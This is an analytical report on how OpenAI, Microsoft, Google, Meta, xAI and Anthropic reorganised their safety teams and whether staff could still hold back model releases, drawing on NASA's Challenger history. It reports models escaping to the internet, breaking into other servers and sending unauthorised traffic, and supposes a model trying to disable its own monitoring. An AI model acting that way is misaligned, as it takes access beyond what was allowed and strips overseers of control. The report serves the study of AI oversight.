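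Several other people left at about the same time. Achiam told colleagues in early July that he was leaving after nine years of safety research. In August the Financial Times reported the departure of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* added that she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Agarwal had left in July. If she still chaired the Safety Advisory Group, it lost its chair in the same month that the safety teams changed managers. That loss could matter more for releases than Achiam's or Bakalar's departure, although it got only one line in the coverage.

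Explanations for the departures differ. Axios attributed OpenAI's personnel changes mainly to strategy, and one of its sources called the wider run of executive exits a long-overdue clearing out of underperformers. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. People resign for many reasons, so the departures alone don't show who had lost an argument about a launch.

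### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reported that the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for biological risk, hacking and other dangers.

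An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company had not disbanded its preparedness team. Research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement (models that help build better models) all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and wrote that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro no longer led it. The Next Web printed the denial above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). It conceded that it should have asked for comment first and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

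Both sides agree that separate people are responsible for separate dangers and that Scandinaro gave up the post. According to The Next Web, he now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, and apparently nobody lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether those leads and their staff still make up one team. An outsider can't settle that, and the disagreement may be partly about what counts as a team.

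For releases, it matters more who now combines the findings on different dangers. The head of Preparedness could say that a model was worrying overall even if no single test was decisive. By OpenAI's account Jain can now do this, but she has less time for it because she also runs the rest of Safety Systems. Under the April 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a critical threshold, using evidence from the evaluators, although The Next Web wrote that the old team owned that decision. The evaluators' influence depended on how well they could present their evidence to the group, so a change of leader could weaken it without any change in the rules.

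The Frontier Governance Framework names a Head of Preparedness, a post that is now vacant. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that the company still had someone in the job. If OpenAI appoints a successor, the denial will look stronger, but if OpenAI quietly deletes the title, the Financial Times report will look more accurate.

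Madry, a former head of the team, left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced in October that he would return in a different job, working on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that neither man gave a formal title for the role. Pachocki said they would look at the pace of progress and what it should mean for the company's strategy. The new role may give Madry more influence over which models OpenAI trains than he would have as head of an evaluation team, but it doesn't replace the person who presented the test results.

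### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI stopped or delayed its own work several times in the months around the merger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the first case, in which the company gave some employees a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused this internal access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and restored limited access. The pause may predate the merger, so the staff who ordered it may well have been working under the old structure.

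In early August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the Critical level for hacking. It moved parts of the testing into more isolated environments and began to consider tighter controls over who could use the model. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and the staged release began two days later. The August measures delayed the work by weeks and changed the terms of the launch but did not prevent it.

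A second, wider pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a flaw in a network setting and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported from the company's own later account. OpenAI has since built a system called the Control Room, which can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. This makes a hold easier to carry out, but it gives safety staff more authority only if they can send the instruction.

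In December, OpenAI also said it had chosen to pause despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It was arguing for shared industry standards, so it had a reason to stress the disadvantage. But 11 days without training or testing its best models would surely be expensive for any developer.

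The clearest case of OpenAI holding back a release came on 28 September, when it said it would delay GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised security concerns about the model. Jain, the head of safety, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This is the best evidence in favour of the new structure, because researchers raised a concern, Jain explained it in public, and OpenAI delayed the release. Her statement doesn't establish who made the decision or whether anyone argued against it. She could have stopped the launch herself or announced a decision that Altman had already made.

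### Three dismissals and a resignation

At about the time of that hold, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and catch it misbehaving. Wang had co-led the programme on safety cases. Days earlier, OpenAI had published its view that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

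The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the firings. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about Astra's design. Within weeks OpenAI started a leak investigation and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected that secrets had gone to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some of the Signal chats with him used disappearing messages. A week later the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

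Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own version in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the July incident, and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had shared a proposal against designs that hide a model's reasoning, and said he removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email, though she had asked the IT department to remove that access. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. The three asked OpenAI to honour its promise to bring in outside auditors, keep models monitorable, and write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

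OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly that an investigation had found clear breaches of the policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns. The Indian Express (2026) printed the reply in full, and OpenAI told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the three had violated policies more than once. A company can have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't check either version. The company agreed with the letter's recommendations, and in November it admitted METR as one of four outside groups, so the researchers' fear that it would drop METR did not come true.

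The letter is still relevant to release decisions because the three addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, which are responsible for safety at OpenAI. The public answer came from research leaders in the part of the company where the three had worked, though the committee may have answered privately. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him.

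The Wall Street Journal also reported friction over how much METR could see. OpenAI said Glaese wanted to be sure that outside groups couldn't view its intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Any OpenAI executive would have protected its model designs, and Anthropic also excludes model architectures from what it shares with METR. But Glaese is responsible for both protecting research secrets and the safety work, so she makes the first decision about how to balance them when they conflict.

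David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, 12 of them according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October, in an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his central argument, that OpenAI's approach of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

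Robinson proposed that AI companies borrow expertise from fields with long experience of safety, and that they develop a new science of whether models behave well when nobody is watching before they build much more capable ones. OpenAI replied, according to Mint, that it is working with more outside evaluators and monitoring models more closely, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had in fact announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra days before. Robinson's objection still stands, because he was criticising a habit of finding problems after the fact, and pausing after an incident is an example of it.

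Robinson worked in Safety Systems, the organisation that moved in July, and saw many launches from the inside. This makes his account unusually strong evidence of production pressure on the safety staff. But he blamed the company's culture and pace, which were in place well before the merger, so his account doesn't show that the new reporting line made the pressure worse.

### Which of the five links moved

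The fifth link, secure resources and jobs, is the only one with a confirmed change, and only in part. The safety teams have a new chain of managers, from Jain to Glaese to Chen, who presumably influence their budgets and careers. There are no public figures for the teams' staff or computing power before and after the merger, so it is unclear whether their resources changed. The dismissals could make the remaining staff feel less secure whatever the reason for them, and Korbak says colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, though NPR and others reported the same worry from his two co-signatories.

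Chen promised better access to information. The researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra evidently had access to it early enough to affect the release, but OpenAI's evaluators had already been seeing models before launch for years. Judging whether access has improved would require the dates on which evaluators received each model.

Chen made a similar promise about the seat where the decision is made. OpenAI hasn't described any new seat, and the Safety Advisory Group's role is the same as before. The group's membership may have changed because Agarwal left, and Jain or Glaese may have more say in practice than Heidecke did, but outsiders can't see whether either is true.

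OpenAI's April 2025 framework stayed in force, so the formal authority to hold back work did not change hands. The company did use that authority more often, and between July and September it held back more work than it had ever announced before. It gave safety staff no published right to hold back work themselves.

The formal route for escalating concerns appears unchanged, but it is uncertain how well it works in practice. Staff can still use the Raising Concerns Policy. In August, after the merger, Balesni discussed his proposal on monitorability with a board member and a senior executive, so a researcher could still reach the top of the company. He lost his job weeks later, for reasons the two sides dispute. Colleagues with concerns about the next launch will probably notice that sequence, and it may discourage them from speaking up even if OpenAI's explanation is accurate. The reporting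 chain has also become more concentrated, since a concern about the research organisation's own conduct now goes to a vice-president of research unless the employee finds another route.

### Why the sequence doesn't prove cause

The dates don't support either the case against OpenAI's merger of safety into research or the case for it very well. Critics could argue that OpenAI lost control of its models after the merger, while its defenders could credit the merger with bringing safety staff closer to decisions, after which the company held back models more than it ever had.

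The July merger can't have created the conditions for the July incident, because OpenAI had already trained the models and set up the tests, and the two employees had warned about monitoring months before. The September incident came after the merger, but it involved a faulty network setting, and no public evidence connects that fault to a change in who managed the safety staff. OpenAI was also looking much harder for unauthorised behaviour by then, so it would probably have found more of it even if its models had behaved no worse.

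The holds have other possible explanations. After July, OpenAI faced scrutiny from reporters, lawmakers and its own employees, many of whom wanted the industry to slow down. Astra had reached a level at which the existing framework required stronger safeguards, regardless of whom the evaluators reported to. With that much scrutiny and a public share sale ahead, OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra under Heidecke as well. The executives who reportedly told staff in the spring to keep to the schedule could have decided differently in September simply because they had seen what happened.

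The effect of OpenAI's new structure can't be isolated, because too much else changed at once and there is no comparison case in which the company kept its old structure. Within a few weeks, the safety teams got a new vice-president, lost the head of Safety Systems and the head of Preparedness, and started work on the most capable model the company had built.

The public record is also more likely to include holds than overruled safety recommendations. OpenAI announces a hold because people notice a missing model and because a hold makes the company look careful. When an executive overrules a safety recommendation and nothing goes wrong, the only trace may be an internal document, and outsiders would most likely not know. The two emails about monitoring became public because an incident followed and someone showed them to a newspaper.

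The holds show that OpenAI could still stop a launch after the merger. They don't show whether the company now stops the right ones, or whether safety staff could block one that Altman and Chen were determined to release. As far as outsiders can tell, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't test the staff's power to do that, because the company's leaders appear to have agreed with them.

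## What have other AI developers done with their safety teams?

OpenAI said its 2026 merger would bring safety staff closer to launch decisions. At a 2022 meeting, Microsoft gave a similar reason for breaking up an ethics team, and a recording of the meeting reached the press.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft transferred most of the team, leaving about seven people. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording in which a corporate vice-president, John Montgomery, told staff that the pressure from the top to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, saying that the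 team was "evolving" and that more of its energy would go into the individual product teams. Five months later, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. It said that over six years it had added people, in that office and on product teams, who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. Former members replied that somebody had to turn the rules into designs. One recalled that product staff would read the principles and say they didn't know how the principles applied. The team had made a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to get designers to imagine how a product could hurt people.

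Microsoft probably didn't lose a check on its launches, because the team's advice doesn't seem to have been binding. In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text prompts. In tests, prompts naming an artist and a medium had produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace where people could buy their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in test countries in the same month it cut the team to seven. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

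If the employees are right, the team could only advise, and Microsoft had already rejected its advice before closing the team. The closure mostly removed people who would have written memos about later problems, rather than people who could block a release. That is still a real loss, because a product manager can't fix a problem they never hear about.

### The joint board that Microsoft bypassed

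Microsoft also had a body that was supposed to review models before release, the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They defined levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet relaying a New Yorker investigation. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's spokesman told the New York Times that the Indian tests hadn't involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed they had.

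Users in India appear to have seen erratic behavior from Microsoft's chatbot months before that behavior became famous in February 2023, when the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine, Fortune (2023) reported. Asked about the earlier encounters, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Microsoft did not mention GPT-4 in its statement.

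OpenAI's directors did not learn of the test from their chief executive, Sam Altman. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which he hadn't mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, later found that it had approved only one.

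The Indian test happened around the time Microsoft was shrinking its ethics team, but no public evidence connects the two. The ethics team was separate from the joint board, whose formal role hadn't changed. The authority to hold a release works only if the release can't physically or contractually go ahead without approval, and Microsoft's product staff could put a model in front of customers without waiting for the board's answer. A company could have this problem even if it avoided every reorganisation discussed in this section.

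Microsoft's current safety framework gives few details about its nearest equivalent to an executive risk officer, so it remains largely unclear who could stop a repeat.

### Google moves responsibility staff in both directions

Google has moved its responsibility staff several times since the start of 2024, and its reasons have not been very consistent. Its Responsible Innovation team used to review internal projects against the company's AI principles. In January 2024 the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and Google transferred 90% of the staff to the Trust and Safety team in its global affairs division. Some employees doubted Google would keep to its goal of responsible development, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

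Three months later Google moved another group the opposite way. Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where he promised more investment in testing. He also said that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features. The note was mostly about making the company faster, but its argument for keeping these teams close to model development is good, because people who test a model need to know how it was trained and what has changed recently.

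In the late summer of 2026, Google moved a team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that team members feared losing access to the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports the same team size and concerns, though it may rely on the same Wall Street Journal report.

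Google answered that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together strengthens "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Its reason in 2024 had been that the teams needed to be near the models, whereas in 2026 it was that they needed to be near each other. Both reasons could be right, because Google was integrating DeepMind more closely with the rest of the company, and access to a model may depend less on department than it once did. But the people who ran the tests were worried, and they would probably know whether their access still depended on their department.

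The move does give the team some independence from model developers, because evaluators who report elsewhere no longer depend for their careers on an executive who has to get Gemini released. That executive is now Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over day-to-day control of DeepMind from its co-founder Demis Hassabis in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work". *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described a laboratory that was already struggling with its schedule.

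Managers in global affairs have a different incentive, though. They have to defend Google to lawmakers, so a report that a new model gives useful help with a pathogen is also a political problem for them. That might lead them to welcome an early warning, but it might also lead them to prefer that nobody write it down.

Little is public about the team's role in launch decisions before or after the move. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates the laboratory's research and projects internally. The council's co-chairs were DeepMind's chief operating officer and its vice-president for responsibility, Helen King. The staff who moved may still be represented on the council if King remains co-chair. Otherwise they will have lost that representation, which matters much more than sitting near the engineers. Google released its next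 frontier model, Argon, within about a month, and the newsletter thezvi described it as too early to assess. Nobody had suggested that the move would delay a launch, and the release shows that it didn't.

### Meta: from a dispersed team to automated reviews

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, The Information reported, moving most members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would bring them closer to product development and that they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. Microsoft had described much the same integration a year earlier, and critics had the same objection, that people inside a product group answer to managers who want to release the product.

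Meta's 2025 changes to risk review bear more directly on who can stop a launch. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of risks to privacy and society. Under the old system, a new feature on Instagram or WhatsApp generally had to wait for human reviewers to approve it. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements that the team itself would check before launch. In most cases, the authority to hold a launch would pass from the reviewers to software and the product teams.

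Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. This division makes sense if Meta sorts decisions correctly, because reviewers who spend less time on minor changes, such as a button's colour, have more time for features aimed at teenagers. But the documents suggested that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director of responsible innovation, told NPR that product managers and engineers aren't mainly judged on privacy and that self-assessments can become box-ticking. A questionnaire also misses any risk that its author didn't think of or that the product team doesn't admit to.

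In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Its compliance chief for products told staff that the company needed fewer people in some roles because of automation. The cuts make the automation harder to reverse, since Meta would have to rehire experienced reviewers if the software missed problems.

These reviews cover features in Meta's apps, while a leadership team makes decisions about the company's most capable models in a separate process. The evidence from Meta's releases in this period is also confounded by other causes. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages. According to Reuters, legal, policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the rules. So the chief ethicist's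 involvement did not prevent the approval of a rule that almost anyone outside the company would reject.

### xAI without a safety department

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives the most extreme case, because the dispute there is about whether a separate safety function should exist. In February 2026 The Verge spoke to people who had left. One called safety "a dead org" at the company, and another said that Musk was trying to make its chatbot, Grok, less restrained because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. Weeks earlier, users had prompted Grok to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and xAI restricted the feature after governments objected.

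Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job, and that he did not want a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders. He pointed to Tesla and SpaceX as safe companies run that way.

He has a point about departments without power. Microsoft's ethicists had a memo and a role-playing game, and neither stopped the release of an image tool. But his answer leaves open who at xAI would notice that a model had become dangerous, and who could then delay it. Someone needs that authority, whatever their title, and xAI's 2025 policy didn't make clear who decided on a release. The former employees may have had grievances, and they don't describe a particular launch that a safety team opposed. The images are better evidence that xAI lacked a working check before release, since a company with one would probably have tested for that misuse.

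### Anthropic adds to security

Anthropic has changed who signs off on releases, which none of the moves at Microsoft or Google is known to have done. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan replaced another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer and took over the officer's share in release decisions.

In 2026 Anthropic also moved engineers into security. By then it had emerged that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had broken into other companies' servers, which Blueprint for Free Speech mentions in its account of the Google move. Unlike Meta's cuts, Anthropic's transfer adds people to the work of containing models and guarding their weights, though it takes those engineers away from whatever else they would have built. A larger security team can find more problems, but it doesn't necessarily gain any say over whether to delay a launch.

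Culture may matter as much as structure, though it is hard to measure from outside. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds much more understanding of the risks among Anthropic's technical staff than at other laboratories, but he still considers Anthropic's appreciation of the problem "woefully insufficient". He has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they think they are better at operations than their rivals. These are one commentator's impressions from conversations.

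The table sets out the moves by their effect on the five links. "No sign" means that no public evidence points to a change.

| Move | Access to information | Seat where the decision is made | Hold authority | Escalation route | Secure resources and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022–23: ethics team dispersed, then closed | Probably weaker at the design stage | No sign | None before or after | No sign | Lost |
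| Google, January 2024: reviewers to Trust and Safety | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No sign | New managers; founder gone |
| Google, April 2024: research teams into DeepMind | Stronger, by Google's account | No sign | No sign | No sign | New managers |
| Google, 2026: DeepMind team to global affairs | Weaker, staff fear | Depends on the council | No sign | No sign | Freer of model developers; transfers refused |
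| Meta, 2023: team dispersed into product groups | Stronger, by Meta's account | No sign | No sign | No sign | Under product managers |
| Meta, 2025: automated reviews and job cuts | Narrowed mostly to a questionnaire | Lost for most reviews | Lost for most reviews | Kept for complex cases | Cut |
| xAI, by 2026: little or no separate function, by ex-staff accounts | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Lost, by those accounts |
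| Anthropic, 2024: new Responsible Scaling Officer | No sign | Kept | Kept, with a new holder | No sign | No sign |
| Anthropic, 2026: engineers into security | Probably stronger | No sign | No sign | No sign | Stronger |

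## How could such a move raise or lower risk?

Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each moved safety staff and said the move would bring those staff closer to the models or products. Critics have usually answered that the staff would lose influence. A danger stops a release only if someone finds it, reports it to whoever makes the release decision, and persuades that person to act. Both sides can be right about the same move, because a reorganisation can help with one of these steps while hurting another.

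### When safety staff lose their place in the decision

Findings can fail to reach decision-makers even if nobody hides them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent ten years studying how NASA judged the risks of the space shuttle before the 1986 Challenger accident, called this structural secrecy. NASA reviewed each flight in four stages. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that engineers at the lowest stage argued for a whole day over thick packages of charts, but by the top review the case took up two pages and ten minutes. The top managers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets kept eroding, but the short version left out the conflicting data, so they couldn't tell how doubtful the case for flying was.

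Separating safety teams from release decisions could easily keep important details from the people who decide. Suppose an evaluator sees a model try to switch off its own monitoring in 3 of 200 trials, and two of the three attempts look planned. If she attends the launch meeting, she can explain this. If a reorganisation takes away her seat, she puts the observation in a report, her manager condenses the report for a vice-president, and the people at the launch meeting hear only that the problem is rare. Everyone involved has been honest, but the people at the meeting don't learn that two of the attempts looked planned.

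Independent safety reviewers can still miss problems. NASA had independent reviewers, but they inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's own engineers considered it serious. Google's evaluators feared a similar problem in 2026, when the company moved them out of DeepMind and away from the developers of Gemini.

Whether safety staff take part in the decision also affects who bears the burden of proof. If they share in the decision, the people who want to launch have to satisfy them, but if they only send comments, the launch date stands unless they can show that the model is dangerous. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that schedule pressure reversed the burden of proof in this way at NASA, and that competition has done the same at AI developers.

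The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, as it often is before a launch. Suppose evaluators have time for only 20 trials of a dangerous behaviour and see none. A model that misbehaves 14% of the time would still pass all 20 about one time in twenty, so the result proves neither that the model is safe nor that it is dangerous. The company then waits for more tests if the launch team has to prove safety, but launches if the evaluators have to prove danger. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove danger, and according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they didn't have enough data to do it.

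A reorganisation needn't have this effect, because a company can make a rule about who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms during training and testing puts it on the people who want to continue, whichever department they work in.

Splitting a team can leave nobody responsible for assessing its findings together. For example, one lead might find that a model is moderately good at hacking, another that it sometimes conceals what it is doing, and a third that the monitoring misses part of its longer tasks. Each lead would report that their finding falls below its threshold, even though the combination is dangerous. At OpenAI, Saachi Jain is now the person positioned to put such findings together. Outside checks probably wouldn't make up for the lack of such a person. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), existing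 checks strengthen confidence in individual technical claims, but there is little evidence that they extend to a company's governance and internal controls.

Experienced people may also leave, taking unwritten knowledge with them, such as which tests tend to mislead and which engineers will answer an urgent question. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were friendly and said they were happy to help, but the ethics staff lacked authority and resources and struggled to get attention for anything that might delay a launch. They relied on persuasion and personal contacts, and frequent reorganisations kept breaking those contacts. A reorganisation therefore probably weakens an adviser more than it weakens someone with hold authority, who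 can stop a launch without personal contacts.

These interviewees may not be typical. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Ethics staff also deal with matters such as fairness and privacy, and people who test whether AI models can help with biological weapons may be taken more seriously.

OpenAI lost a lot of this kind of knowledge when David Robinson resigned. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, in the newsletter thezvi, points out that he had been the lead writer of the system card for Astra. Vaughan's work suggests, though, that individuals matter less than one might expect. NASA kept making the same decision about the seals while the people making it changed. Vaughan concluded that replacing staff would not prevent another accident, since their successors would face the same pressures. If she is right,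 keeping the same experts won't help much either unless the new structure gives them influence.

Duties can also lapse during the handover. Safety staff do many small jobs that are not in any job description, such as rerunning a test after a late change to the model or checking that an old filter still works in a new product. When a company splits a team, managers reassign the jobs they know about, and each group may assume that the other has taken on the rest. This risk is temporary, unlike the others, but it peaks in the first weeks after a move, when a company that releases models every few months may well have a launch.

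Understanding a warning can also take longer than moving a team, so the person who remembers the first sign may no longer be there when its significance becomes clear. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but didn't grasp its significance until an audit in July. Nobody has linked that delay to the merger of OpenAI's safety and research teams, which also came in July.

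### What integration could improve

Safety staff who work inside a development team can act long before a launch meeting. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. An evaluator who hears early about a flawed training task can get an engineer to change it before the company spends weeks of computing time on it. If she objected a month later, the company would have to repeat the training, and managers would have a strong reason to dismiss the objection.

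Integrated staff also learn more. Barkett and colleagues observe that people learn to assess the most advanced systems by building them, so that expertise concentrates where development happens. They use this point to explain why outside overseers are falling behind, but it applies equally to a company's own evaluators if the company moves them away from development. This is in tension with the paper's call for safety departments insulated from launch schedules.

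Fixes can be quicker too, because an evaluator can walk over to an engineer instead of filing a report and waiting for a committee. Less paperwork may even help people pay closer attention. A NASA manager told Vaughan that as the launch rate rose, his staff were "getting buried" and had trouble keeping the documents straight. However, a fix agreed in conversation leaves no record. Ten such fixes in a month might mean something is wrong with how the company trains its models, but nobody above the team would know how many there had been.

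Integrated staff may also come to judge risks as their colleagues do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the usual reason for separating risk assessors from decision-makers, that it helps prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety. This reasoning assumes that assessors see the danger and would object if free to. Vaughan found that before the Challenger launch, NASA's engineers and managers had agreed, flight after flight, that the damage to the shuttle's seals was acceptable. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the assessments that supported this agreement.

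### How people get used to warning signs

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People gradually come to treat as normal something they first saw as a warning. At NASA, engineers would find unexpected damage to the seals after a flight and treat it as a possible danger. They would analyse it, work out how much damage the seals could tolerate, and class the risk as acceptable. When the next flight came back safely, the analysis seemed right, and the limit became a precedent. When worse damage appeared, they repeated these steps, starting from the limit they had already accepted.

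Each sign was also easy to misread on its own. A flight might show damage, and then several flights after a repair might show none, so the repair seemed to have worked. Later the damage became so common that it no longer stood out.

Vaughan found that the managers had followed the rules. She had expected to find misconduct, because the official inquiry described managers who broke rules to keep to the schedule. But a manager who waived a launch constraint, for example, completed an extra review and signed a document that recorded it. The problem is hard to catch because an auditor who checks whether staff followed the procedure will find that they did.

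Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for the same drift exist at AI developers. They find four causes of it in the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: production pressure, false reassurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They say each AI release without a disaster makes both the model and the tests look sound, so it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests next time. Developers also define, run and enforce those tests themselves. A company could therefore complete every safety procedure and still be heading for a catastrophe.

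The three cases are all disasters, which Barkett and colleagues chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare, so AI developers probably have them too. But if nearly every hazardous organisation drifts in this way, finding drift at OpenAI or Google is weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

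The technology also differs. NASA flew much the same seals repeatedly, and its engineers could measure the erosion. AI developers replace their models every few months, and it is often unclear whether an odd behaviour is a warning or normal for the system. A safe launch of the last model is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than a safe shuttle flight was, and relying on it is a worse mistake than NASA's. However, safety frameworks call for fresh tests of new models, which ought to keep developers from relying on past launches, at least if the thresholds stay the same. AI developers also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

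OpenAI's recent record fits both readings. Its executives reportedly answered the warning about monitoring by saying that the tests had to go ahead quickly, which looks like drift. The 11-day halt in September looks like an organisation taking an anomaly seriously. Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is "consistent with" drift but does not prove it, and that it could equally reflect companies learning under difficult conditions.

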